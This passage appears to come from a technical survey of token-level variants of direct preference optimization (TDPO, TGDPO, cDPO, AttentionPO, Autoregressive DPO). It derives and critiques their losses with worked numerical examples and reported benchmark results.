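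Two later comparisons are less favourable to TDPO, though neither is a fair test. Zhu and colleagues found TDPO within one point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in four set-ups, but they scaled its divergence term by 0.01, which makes TDPO almost the same as DPO. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, TDPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 11 points below DPO's for both starting models, but only DPO's settings came from an earlier search for the best values.

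### TGDPO: weights from an earlier DPO run

TGDPO needs a reward for each token and gets it from a model that has already gone through DPO. If $\hat\ell_i$ is that model's log-ratio for token $i$ and $\hat\beta$ is the constant used in its training, the guidance is $\hat r_i = \hat\beta\,\hat\ell_i$. A second training run uses the weights

$$a_i^w = 1 + \alpha\, \hat r_i^w, \qquad a_i^l = 1 - \alpha\, \hat r_i^l.$$

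Suppose the guidance equals the log-ratios in the four-token example and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The chosen tokens then have weights of 1.25, 0.90, 1.45 and 1.15, and the rejected tokens 0.95, 0.70, 1.40 and 0.90. The third position, where the earlier model most clearly separated the responses, gets the most weight.

A weight of 0.90 is still positive, so a chosen token with negative guidance is pushed up by its own gradient term, only less strongly. Zhu and colleagues say that such a token will gradually become less probable, but that doesn't follow from the loss.

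They tested the method on three small instruction-tuned models, using two reward models to label the largest model's responses. The table gives win rates in per cent for DPO and then TGDPO.

| Model and source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 43.9 | 30.4 → 34.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 42.5 | 36.2 → 40.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 35.8 | 23.2 → 25.4 |
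| Gemma-2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 43.0 | 26.4 → 30.7 |

MT-Bench results were mixed, and the score for Llama-3 8B with ArmoRM labels dropped from 8.2 to 7.9. TGDPO also seemed to tolerate long training. By the time the training loss had converged, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had fallen to 30.7% and SimPO's to 4.6%, while TGDPO's was still 43.9%.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. In the first row, the published settings are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat\beta = 0.01$, so a token that the earlier model made 100 times as probable has a weight of only 1.023. With weights this close to 1, the loss is almost the same as the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$. Yet DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ had a win rate of 34.8%, 9.1 points below TGDPO. The settings don't explain that gap, so the implementation may differ from the published description.

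Zhu and colleagues also took guidance from the weaker DPO model with the 34.8% win rate and still reached 42.8%. They interpret this as robustness, but the result would also occur if the guidance had little effect.

### cDPO and other ways of finding the important tokens

cDPO looks for critical tokens, the few tokens in a wrong solution that lead it astray. It trains one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the same token after the same prefix. In the wrong cookie answer, the first copy might give the final "8" a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.40, while both would find "dozen" about equally likely. The contrast marks the "8" as critical, and its weight in the loss rises accordingly.

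Unlike temporal decay, this method relies on the content of the answer, but it requires two extra models. Oi and colleagues later combined cDPO with Autoregressive DPO as cADPO. TIS-DPO uses a similar contrast to estimate token importance and can also obtain its two models by giving one model different prompts. OTPO avoids extra models by computing weights from the distances between the tokens' hidden states.

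If two responses differ in only a few places, comparing their text can find the important tokens directly. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models for therapeutic conversations with autistic children, where a model should not affirm a child's mistake to be agreeable. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite responses with as few changes as possible, which gave 912 training pairs after an expert's review. In the rejected response, edited tokens get a weight above 1 and shared tokens get a weight below 1. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1.

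A human expert judged responses to 182 test prompts. Across three models, the share of responses without such agreement was 80% to 88% for DPO, 79% to 91% for OTPO and 89% to 93% for TD-DPO. The test prompts came from the same procedure as the training data, so the result mainly shows that the method works when the fault is known to be local.

Part of this gain may come from the text the two responses share. Under DPO, the gradients on a shared opening cancel. Here, the chosen response raises the opening's probability more than the rejected response lowers it, so training makes the opening more likely, much as ordinary fine-tuning would. TGDPO also upsets the cancellation, because it gives a shared token a weight of $1 + \alpha \hat r$ in one response and $1 - \alpha \hat r$ in the other.

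*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) doesn't fit the template, because its token-level term is outside the sigmoid. The term penalises rejected tokens whose log-ratios are unusually high for their response, and this penalty doesn't shrink as the margin grows. In the four-token example, it would probably single out the second rejected token, which has a log-ratio of 0.6. Ji and Wan report win rates of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 64.1% on Arena-Hard, with relative gains over DPO of 10.6% and 12.9%.

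### Weights from the model's own attention

AttentionPO gets its weights by prompting the reference model to choose the better of the two responses. When a language model computes the next token, its attention mechanism assigns each earlier token a number for how much the model draws on it. AttentionPO calculates the weights from these numbers in four steps.

1. The reference model reads both responses, without the preference label, and gives its verdict as a single token, "A" or "B".
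2. The method records how much attention the verdict token pays to each response token in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads.
3. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results.
4. It scales the weights of each response so that they average 1, and resets the first token to that average, because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it says.

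This takes two extra passes through the model per pair and no extra training. The weights are very uneven. In the data for the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, the heaviest token in a response typically had about 33 times the average weight. Tokens such as "Yes", "No", "False" and "doesn" were among the heaviest. They can be decisive in an answer, but a model that has to give a verdict might also attend to them because they resemble verdicts.

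| Benchmark | DPO, base | AttentionPO, base | DPO, instruct | AttentionPO, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 22.9 | 21.6 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 38.5 | 49.7 | 54.0 | 52.1 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 7.19 |

AttentionPO thus outperforms DPO on different benchmarks depending on the starting model. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 1.41 on MT-Bench over the untrained instruct model, but its results table gives 0.41. OTPO, tested in the same experiments, performed closer to DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 24.2% and 51.3%.

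The experimenters also tried a cruder source of weights, asking the instruct model to divide each response into parts and rate each part's importance from 1 to 5. This worked for only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, so they trained for five passes instead of one. The resulting model scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, 9 points above AttentionPO, but scored lower than AttentionPO on the other two benchmarks. Precise weights for individual tokens may therefore matter less than the method implies.

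### What unequal weights do to the optimum

DPO's loss has the same optimum as the RLHF objective, and the partition function cancels exactly. Neither property is guaranteed once the weights differ or the loss has an offset. In the earlier two-token example, the response AA had a reward of 2 and the other three had 0. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited comparisons of all four responses, three losses lead to the following probabilities:

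| Loss | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.711 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| TDPO, first version | 0.644 | 0.087 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 for the two tokens | 0.738 | 0.014 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

All three losses fit the preferences perfectly, but only DPO gives equally good responses equal probabilities. TDPO scores the first token as if the reference model would generate the second, so it undervalues A as a first token. With unequal weights, AB is about one-ninth as probable as BA, even though they have the same reward.

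Raising a token's weight also increases its gradient during training, but at the optimum a smaller log-ratio accounts for the same reward. In the last row, the first token has three times the weight of the second. The probability of an opening A is lower than under DPO (0.752 against 0.807), while the probability of a second A is higher (0.982 against 0.881). Temporal decay therefore speeds up learning on early tokens but keeps them closer to the reference model at the optimum.

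Weights like these still have an exact derivation if they depend only on the prefix before the token. Multiply the KL penalty at each prefix $s$ by $a(s)$. The value equation becomes

$$V(s) = \beta\, a(s) \log \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{[r(s,v) + V(s,v)]/(\beta\, a(s))},$$

and the optimal policy satisfies $\beta\, a(s_i)\,\ell_i = r(s_i,y_i) + V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i)$. The values then cancel as they did without weights. The objective is no longer the original one, but the loss does solve it.

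This argument fails if a weight depends on the token itself or on later text. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. A policy that writes the first token 40% of the time and the second 60% has a weighted penalty of −0.08. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the weighted penalty isn't a KL divergence, and it can reward the policy for drifting from the reference model.

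TGDPO's derivation has another gap. It optimises each token separately, which leaves a partition function for every prefix. The two responses have different prefixes after they diverge, so these terms don't cancel, and the preference probability contains the extra quantity

$$\beta \sum_i a_i^w \log Z(s_i^w) - \beta \sum_i a_i^l \log Z(s_i^l).$$

Zhu and colleagues drop this term because nobody can compute it. They argue that removing it can't change which of two policies gives the observed label a higher probability, because the term doesn't depend on the policy and the sigmoid is increasing. This is correct for a single pair, but the loss adds up many pairs, and the term affects how much each one counts. Suppose annotators judge the same pair repeatedly and prefer one response 73% of the time. If the term is 1, the best fit has a weighted log-ratio difference of 0, because $\sigma(0 + 1)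 \approx 0.73$. Without the term, the best fit has a difference of 1.

The two-token example shows the contradiction even when all weights are 1. If the reward of 2 arrives at the second token, TGDPO's separate problem for the first token contains no reward, and the resulting policy writes AA only 44% of the time. But with weights of 1, TGDPO's loss is the DPO loss, whose optimum writes AA 71% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also use their argument to obtain R-DPO's loss by adding a length term to DPO's. If adding this term left the optimum unchanged, R-DPO's penalty should have no lasting effect on length, but it clearly shortened responses in the MultiPref experiment. TGDPO may still be a useful heuristic, but its derivation doesn't establish what the loss optimises.

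In AttentionPO's derivation, the partition function depends only on the prompt and cancels if each response's token weights are fixed. But the judge reads both responses together, so a response's weights can change depending on which response it is paired with. When they do, the response has no single reward for the Bradley-Terry model to compare.

The optimum isn't exact either. The objective averages over responses from the policy, while the weighted log-probabilities define a different distribution, so the expression to minimise is not a KL divergence. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* acknowledges this in an appendix and calls the true optimum intractable. It bounds the total variation distance between that optimum and the policy it derives (the largest difference in the probability the two give to any event). The bound shrinks to zero as the weights approach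 uniformity, but AttentionPO's weights are far from uniform. With responses of 357 tokens and a largest weight of 33, the bound is about 21 even if no log-ratio exceeds 0.01, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

### Why researchers call these methods token-level

In TDPO, "token-level" describes the derivation and the divergence at each prefix, while in TGDPO, cDPO and AttentionPO it describes the weights. In all four methods, annotators still compare only complete responses and give no information about individual tokens, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns one probability to the outcome of that comparison.

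Weights also don't stop a large margin at one position from weakening the update at the others, because all positions still share the factor $\sigma(-m)$. In the four-token example, doubling the weight at the second position raises the update factor there from 0.198 to 0.71. If the margin at the third position then grows from 1.7 to 5, the update factor at the second position drops to 0.04.

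## Autoregressive DPO: one comparison at each prefix

Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) gives every position its own sigmoid, so the positions no longer share one update factor. Oi and colleagues derive this by defining a reward for each prefix of a response and modelling the preference as a product of Bradley-Terry comparisons, one per prefix.

Oi and colleagues start from the fact that DPO's derivation introduces an autoregressive network only in its last step. In a plain-language summary for ICML, they call this "a subtle internal inconsistency", which is too strong given the chain rule. But they also ask whether the derivation can be set up so that the optimal policy is autoregressive before the network replaces it, and their answer leads to a new loss.

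### DPO in terms of two energies

The Boltzmann distribution gives each option $a$ with energy $E(a)$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E(a)}$, as in the energy-based preference model described earlier. Oi and colleagues restate DPO with two energies for a response:

$$E_1(x,y) = -r(x,y), \qquad E_2(x,y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The likelihood energy $E_1$ describes the annotator. Normalising $e^{-E_1}$ over the two responses in a preference pair gives the Bradley-Terry probability. The posterior energy $E_2$ describes the policy and satisfies $e^{-E_2} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so normalising $e^{-E_2}$ over all possible responses gives the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

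The two distributions can differ a lot even though they share a reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model produces the better one 20% of the time. The annotator prefers the better response 73% of the time. The optimal policy produces it with probability $0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8)$, or about 40% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.

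The energies satisfy $E_1 = \beta\,[E_2 + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}]$. This equation links the annotator's reward to the policy's probabilities, and the rest of the derivation runs as before. So far only the notation is new. It is useful because it separates the annotator's comparison from the policy's normalising sum. These are the two places where DPO treats a response as a whole, and ADPO changes both.

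### A reward for every prefix

The prefix closure is the set of all prefixes of all possible responses, including the empty prefix and the complete responses themselves. If the possible responses are AA, AB, BA and BB, the prefix closure has seven members: the empty prefix, A, B and the four responses. Oi and colleagues define a reward $r^*(x, y_{\le i})$ on this set, where $y_{\le i}$ is the prefix that ends with token $i$. The two energies become

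$$E_1^*(x, y_{\le i}) = -r^*(x, y_{\le i}), \qquad E_2^*(x, y_{\le i}) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, r^*(x, y_{\le i}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x).$$

The posterior energy includes the reference model's probability for only the latest token, so the prefix reward is best understood as a reward for adding that token to the text before it. In the wrong cookie answer, for example, the token "8" could get a high reward in "8 dozen" and a low one as the final result. The rewards along a response add up to its total reward. Each prefix reward is the same kind of quantity as the token reward $r(s_i, y_i)$ in the token-level analysis by Rafailov and colleagues.

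The prefix-wise Bradley-Terry model then compares the two responses at every length:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \sigma\big(r^*(x, y^w_{\le i}) - r^*(x, y^l_{\le i})\big).$$

If the comparisons are independent, this is the probability that the chosen response wins all $T$ of them. Suppose the reward differences at four positions are 0.4, −0.8, 1.7 and 0.1. The factors are 0.599, 0.310, 0.846 and 0.525, and their product is 0.082. DPO would add the differences first and give the same label a probability of 0.802. In the product, a large lead at one position can't make up for a loss at another, because no factor exceeds 1. *TokenRatio* (2026) also belongs to this family, since it assumes a Bradley-Terry comparison at every token step.

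Annotators compare only the complete responses, and ADPO applies their label at every prefix. The same group's shorter account in Japanese, *自己回帰性を組み込んだ直接選好最適化* (大井, 鵜飼 and colleagues, 2026), describes this as comparing the responses in small pieces and adding up the outcomes.

### Normalising the policy one token at a time

The second change concerns the policy. DPO normalises $e^{-E_2}$ over all complete responses, whereas ADPO normalises $e^{-E_2^*}$ over the tokens that could come next:

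$$p_2(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\, e^{r^*(x,\, y_{\le i})/\beta}}{Z(x, y_{<i})}, \qquad Z(x, y_{<i}) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid y_{<i}, x)\, e^{r^*(x,\, (y_{<i}, v))/\beta}.$$

This local partition function sums over the vocabulary rather than over every possible response, and $(y_{<i}, v)$ is the earlier text with token $v$ appended. The product of the next-token probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the policy is already autoregressive before any network replaces it.

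Solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x, y_{\le i}) = \beta\,\ell_i + \beta \log Z(x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the token's log-ratio with $p_2$ as the policy. In DPO, the corresponding last term depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses. Here it depends on the text before the token. It still cancels up to and including the first position where the responses differ, because both have the same text before that position. From the next position on, the earlier texts differ, and their partition functions generally do too.

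Oi and colleagues remove the term by choosing which reward enters the preference model. They subtract it from the original reward:

$$r^{\circ}(x, y_{\le i}) = r^*(x, y_{\le i}) - \beta \log Z(x, y_{<i}).$$

The rewards of all tokens that could follow the same prefix fall by the same amount, so the next-token probabilities don't change, and the partition function of the new reward is 1 at every prefix. The new reward therefore measures how good a token is relative to the alternatives at that prefix. ADPO uses this reward in the Bradley-Terry comparisons, which amounts to assuming that annotators' preferences follow it.

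### The sum moves outside the sigmoid

With a partition function of 1, the reward is just $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio, and the reward difference at position $i$ is the margin $d_i$. Replacing $p_2$ with the policy in training and taking the negative logarithm of the product gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \sigma(d_i)\right], \qquad d_i = \beta\,\big(\ell_i^w - \ell_i^l\big).$$

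DPO's loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log \sigma(\sum_i d_i)]$. Both losses use the same token probabilities and differ only in whether the sum comes before or after the log-sigmoid. A unit can also contain several tokens. If the whole response is one unit, there is only one comparison and ADPO reduces to DPO.

In the four-token example, ADPO's loss is 2.496 and DPO's is 0.220. The second position contributes 1.171, nearly half of ADPO's total, because its margin of −0.8 favours the rejected response.

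ADPO's loss for a pair is never lower than DPO's. Since $-\log \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, the comparison comes down to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{T} \big(1 + e^{-d_i}\big) \;\ge\; 1 + e^{-(d_1 + \dots + d_T)}.$$

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives both terms on the right plus other positive terms. A low ADPO loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, but the reverse isn't true. For example, margins of −5 and 10 give a DPO loss of 0.007 and an ADPO loss of 5.007.

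For a fixed total margin, the ADPO loss is lowest when all the margins are equal, because $-\log \sigma$ is convex. Four margins of 0.35 have the same total as those in the example, so the DPO loss stays at 0.220, but the ADPO loss falls to 2.13. An even spread may suit a difference in tone that runs through the whole response, but it suits the cookie answers less well, because the error there is in one number.

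### What Oi and colleagues claim to prove

Three results in the paper concern the rewards that an autoregressive policy can represent.

In Proposition 1, two prefix rewards are equivalent if they differ by a function $f(x, y_{<i})$ of the prompt and the earlier tokens, which shifts the reward of every candidate next token by the same amount. Oi and colleagues claim that if the reference model gives every token a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio for some autoregressive model $\pi$. The proof constructs $\pi$ with the local normalisation above. Only one reward in the class can have this form, because the next-token probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes $f$ at every prefix. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used the same argument for complete responses, with a shift that depends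 only on the prompt. Proposition 1 applies it at each prefix, treating the text so far as part of the prompt.

We can write any reward for complete responses as a sum of prefix rewards (Lemma 1). The simplest way is to give every unfinished prefix a reward of 0 and assign the whole reward to the final token. Other decompositions also work, but the reward of a prefix can't depend on what comes after it. Suppose AA has a reward of 2 and AB a reward of 0. Dividing each reward equally between the two tokens isn't valid, because the first A would get a reward of 1 in AA and 0 in AB.

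Theorem 1 combines the two results. Any reward for complete responses can be written as a sum of prefix rewards, and each prefix reward can be replaced with its representative from Proposition 1. The token log-ratios then add up to the log-ratio of the response. Oi and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model can represent every reward class consistent with the prefix-wise Bradley-Terry model, with the reward equal to $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio. They stress the word "autoregressive", which DPO's own theorem doesn't contain.

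The token-level analysis by Rafailov and colleagues already included a theorem with the same formula for each token's reward. Its notion of equivalence is stricter, because the reward shifts it allows must cancel along a response and so can't affect how complete responses compare. The shifts in Proposition 1 don't have to cancel, so they can change the total rewards of two responses by different amounts, and the equality in Theorem 1 holds only in this weaker sense. The earlier analysis still made a single comparison between the total rewards of two responses, so ADPO's main novelty is its preference model.

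Oi and colleagues also claim that ADPO preserves the optimal policy of the RLHF objective. If the prefix rewards sum to the response's reward, the posterior energies along the response sum to $E_2$, and normalising $e^{-E_2}$ over complete responses gives $\pi^*$. But ADPO normalises its policy at each prefix, which can give a different distribution.

### A separate weight at each position

For one preference pair, the gradient of the ADPO loss is

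$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\beta \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sigma(-d_i)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^w \mid y_{<i}^w, x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^l \mid y_{<i}^l, x)\big].$$

DPO has the same gradient terms but multiplies all of them by $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the total margin. The weights in the four-token example are:

| Position | Margin | ADPO weight | DPO weight |
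|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.401 | 0.198 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.690 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.198 |

ADPO puts the most weight on the second position, where the policy favours the rejected response, and the least on the third, where it already strongly favours the chosen one. If the third margin rose from 1.7 to 5, DPO's weight would fall to 0.009 at every position, while ADPO's would fall to 0.007 at the third position and stay the same at the other three.

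These weights come from the policy's current margins and, unlike those in TGDPO or AttentionPO, require no estimate of which tokens matter. The two tokens at each position share a weight, so a token's weight depends partly on which token happens to be at the same position in the other response. At the second position, for example, the chosen token has a log-ratio of −0.2 and the rejected one 0.6, and both get a weight of 0.690.

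Where the two responses share an opening, the margins are 0. Each shared position has a weight of 0.5, but the two gradients inside the brackets are identical and cancel, as they do in DPO. Length normalisation and some token weights can make a shared opening more or less probable, a side effect that ADPO avoids.

### Equal gradients at the start of training

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is 0. ADPO's weights are all $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and so is DPO's single weight. Both methods therefore have the same gradient,

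$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)\big],$$

and with the same data and optimiser settings their first updates are identical. The losses themselves differ (0.693 for DPO and 2.773 for ADPO with four tokens), but at this point the difference has no effect on the update. Comparing prefixes gives the policy no extra information about which tokens caused the preference.

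The methods separate once the margins move away from 0. For small margins, with $d$ again the total, the losses for one pair are approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d^2}{8}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} \approx T \log 2 - \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{T} d_i^2.$$

The first updates match because the linear terms match. The quadratic terms slow training as the margins grow. DPO's quadratic term contains the square of the total margin, which includes products such as $d_1 d_2$, so a larger margin at one position weakens the update at another. ADPO's contains only the square of each separate margin.

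In a long response, this makes a large difference. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and the margin is the same at every position:

| Margin at each position | Total margin | DPO weight | ADPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.498 |
| 0.025 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.494 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.488 |

When DPO's weight on the pair has fallen nearly to zero, ADPO's updates are still at almost full strength. The same $\beta$ therefore restrains the policy much less under ADPO. With equal margins at 200 positions, $\beta$ would have to be 200 times larger for ADPO's weight to fall as early as DPO's.

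The continued updates help at positions where the policy still favours the wrong token, but they can also do harm. For example, the wrong cookie answer might end with a friendly closing sentence that has nothing to do with the error. DPO stops lowering that sentence's probability once the wrong number has produced a large enough margin, but ADPO keeps lowering the probability of each token in the sentence until the margin at that token's position is large.

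## Feedback length and the measured results of Autoregressive DPO

ADPO can compare two responses token by token, or it can group the tokens into segments and give each pair of segments its own sigmoid. A single segment gives DPO, and one token per segment gives the token-by-token loss. Oi and colleagues call the number of segments the feedback length, and much of their experimental work tests how large it should be.

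### Token length and feedback length

The token length of a response, $\mu(y)$, is the number of tokens in it, which depends on the model's vocabulary. The feedback length, $\mu'(y)$, is the number of units into which the preference model divides the response, each with its own Bradley-Terry comparison. DPO compares complete responses, so its feedback length is always 1, regardless of token length.

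Oi and colleagues trace this value to RLHF, where an annotator or a reward model gives each response a single score. They argue that researchers adopted it without noticing, which is why most variants of DPO keep the sum inside the sigmoid. The tokeniser determines the token length and the preference model determines the feedback length, so the theory does not require the two to be equal.

The term "feedback length" is a little misleading. A preference pair with 256 segments still has only one label, so a greater feedback length means applying the same feedback more often without adding any.

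With segments, the loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{\mu'} \log \sigma(d_i), \qquad d_i = \beta\,\big(S_i^w - S_i^l\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of the token log-ratios in segment $i$. The four-token example gives the following values:

| Segments | Margins | Loss | Weight on the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.198 |
| 2 | −0.4, 1.8 | 1.066 | 0.599 |
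| 4 | 0.4, −0.8, 1.7, 0.1 | 2.496 | 0.690 |

With two segments, the first two tokens share a weight of 0.599 and the last two share a weight of 0.142. The first token gets the larger weight even though its own margin favours the chosen response, because the second token makes the segment's margin negative.

Splitting a segment always raises the loss, by the same inequality that puts ADPO's loss above DPO's. A lower loss at one feedback length therefore isn't evidence that it works better. The segment margins still add up to 1.4 for any split, so splitting doesn't remove the effect of response length on the total margin. In the earlier example, a 200-token response led a 100-token one by 1.0 purely because of its length, and that lead is the same at any feedback length.

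### Fixed windows and fixed numbers of segments

Oi and colleagues define two ways of splitting a response into segments. The first, which they call the static family, pads the shorter response in each pair with end-of-text tokens until both have the same length $T$, then cuts both into segments of $k$ tokens. This gives $T/k$ segments, rounded up, and the last may be shorter. Setting $k = 1$ gives the token-by-token loss, and setting $k \geq T$ gives DPO.

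Padding creates a problem when one response is longer than the other. Suppose the chosen response has six tokens, the rejected one has four, and $k$ is 2. The third comparison pairs the chosen response's last two tokens with padding. Training software normally ignores padding, which amounts to giving it a log-ratio of 0, so only the chosen response contributes to this comparison. In their Japanese paper, 大井 and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons may be undesirable.

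The second way, the adaptive family, fixes the number of segments at $m$ and makes them as equal as possible. To find where segment $i$ ends, multiply the token length by $i/m$ and round down:

$$e_i = \lfloor \mu(y) \cdot i/m \rfloor.$$

Segment $i$ starts with the token after $e_{i-1}$ and ends with token $e_i$. A ten-token response with $m = 4$ has segments of 2, 3, 2 and 3 tokens. Every response has the same feedback length, so padding is unnecessary. Setting $m = 1$ gives DPO.

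When ADPO splits each response into a fixed number of segments, $m$, it compares segments at the same relative position. For example, if $m$ is 4, the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, ADPO compares tokens 51–100 of the chosen response with tokens 26–50 of the rejected one.

This also affects shared openings. Suppose the first 40 tokens of these two responses are identical. Token 30 is in the first segment of the chosen response but the second segment of the rejected one, so its two gradients have different weights and no longer cancel. If the margins of the first two segments are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.27 and 0.50, and training makes the shared token less probable. With fixed windows, shared tokens are always in matching segments, so their gradients cancel. When the lengths differ, ADPO is therefore not neutral towards shared openings in the fixed-number family,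 which Oi and colleagues use for their main results.

### More segments than tokens

The definition behind both families requires every segment to contain at least one token. The fixed-number formula breaks this rule when a response has fewer than $m$ tokens, because some segments are then empty and the others contain one token each.

Suppose $m = 8$, the chosen response has four tokens and the rejected response has three. The formula puts the chosen tokens in segments 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the rejected tokens in segments 3, 6 and 8. Segments 6 and 8 therefore contain a token from each response, while segments 2 and 4 contain only a chosen token and segment 3 only a rejected one. Segments 1, 5 and 7 are empty.

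An empty segment has a margin of 0, so it adds a constant 0.693 to the loss and has no gradient. A segment with one token does have a gradient, but it no longer compares the two responses, and the token is in effect a separate example labelled good or bad. For a chosen token with log-ratio $\ell$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta \ell)$, which falls as the token becomes more probable relative to the reference model. For a rejected token, the loss is $-\log \sigma(-\beta \ell)$, which falls as the token becomes less probable.

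This can affect a large part of the loss. The table applies the formula to a chosen response of 140 tokens and a rejected one of 120:

| $m$ | Segments with tokens from both | Chosen only | Rejected only | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 72 | 68 | 48 | 68 |
| 512 | 36 | 104 | 84 | 288 |

With $m = 256$, 116 of the 188 non-empty segments are one-sided. A fixed window of one token would give 120 ordinary comparisons and only 20 against padding. For responses of this length, the fixed-number family makes the problem it was meant to solve much worse.

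The GSM8K responses in these experiments were probably about 135 tokens long. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), who introduced cDPO in *Critical Tokens Matter*, sampled 64 completions from each token of a wrong GSM8K answer to find which token had made it wrong. This took 581,425 tokens per answer on average. If the completions were about as long as the rest of the original answer, an answer of $L$ tokens would need about $32L^2$ tokens, which gives $L \approx 135$. This is a rough estimate for one model, Llama-3-8B. Oi and colleagues followed the same procedure, but each of their four models wrote its own training responses, so the lengths may differ for the other three.

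Unless the code treats short responses specially, many of the pairs probably had fewer tokens than segments at $m = 256$, and nearly all did at $m = 512$. This did not necessarily hurt the results. DPO can lower the loss while the chosen response becomes less probable, and a one-sided segment counteracts this because its loss rises whenever a chosen token's probability falls below the reference model's. Some of ADPO's benefit at these settings may come from this effect and have little to do with comparing prefixes.

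### Results on mathematics problems

For the mathematics experiments, Oi and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, the first three as base models. Each model answered every training problem 64 times. For each problem, the researchers randomly selected one correct answer as the chosen response and one wrong answer as the rejected response. They left out problems the model always got right or always got wrong.

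Training lasted three passes over the data with $\beta = 1$. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The main version of ADPO had 256 segments. cADPO applied cDPO's token weights inside each segment.

The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly. None of the models trained on the harder competition problems in MATH500.

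| Model | Benchmark | DPO | ADPO | cDPO | cADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 64.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| | MATH500 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| | MATH500 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | GSM8K | 87.0 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 91.7 |
| | MATH500 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 67.8 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 73.5 |
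| | MATH500 | 32.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 35.4 |

ADPO outscored DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.7 points, and cADPO outscored cDPO in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. On GSM8K, ADPO's average gain over DPO was 2.1 points, and cADPO's over cDPO was 1.0. For Qwen and DeepSeek, cDPO's token weights raised the GSM8K score more than ADPO did, although cDPO also used twice the learning rate.

Over three training runs, the standard deviation for DPO and ADPO was at most 0.29 points on GSM8K and 0.73 on MATH500, so the GSM8K gains are clearly larger than the noise from training. But these figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. MATH500 has 500 problems, which gives a single score a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error is smaller for the difference between two methods tested on the same problems, but a gain of 1.4 points is still only seven more problems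 solved. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single MATH500 gain.

The table's scores also seem to come from single runs. Every MATH500 score is a multiple of 0.2, as the score from one run on 500 problems must be, whereas averages of three runs would often fall between those multiples.

### How strong was the DPO baseline?

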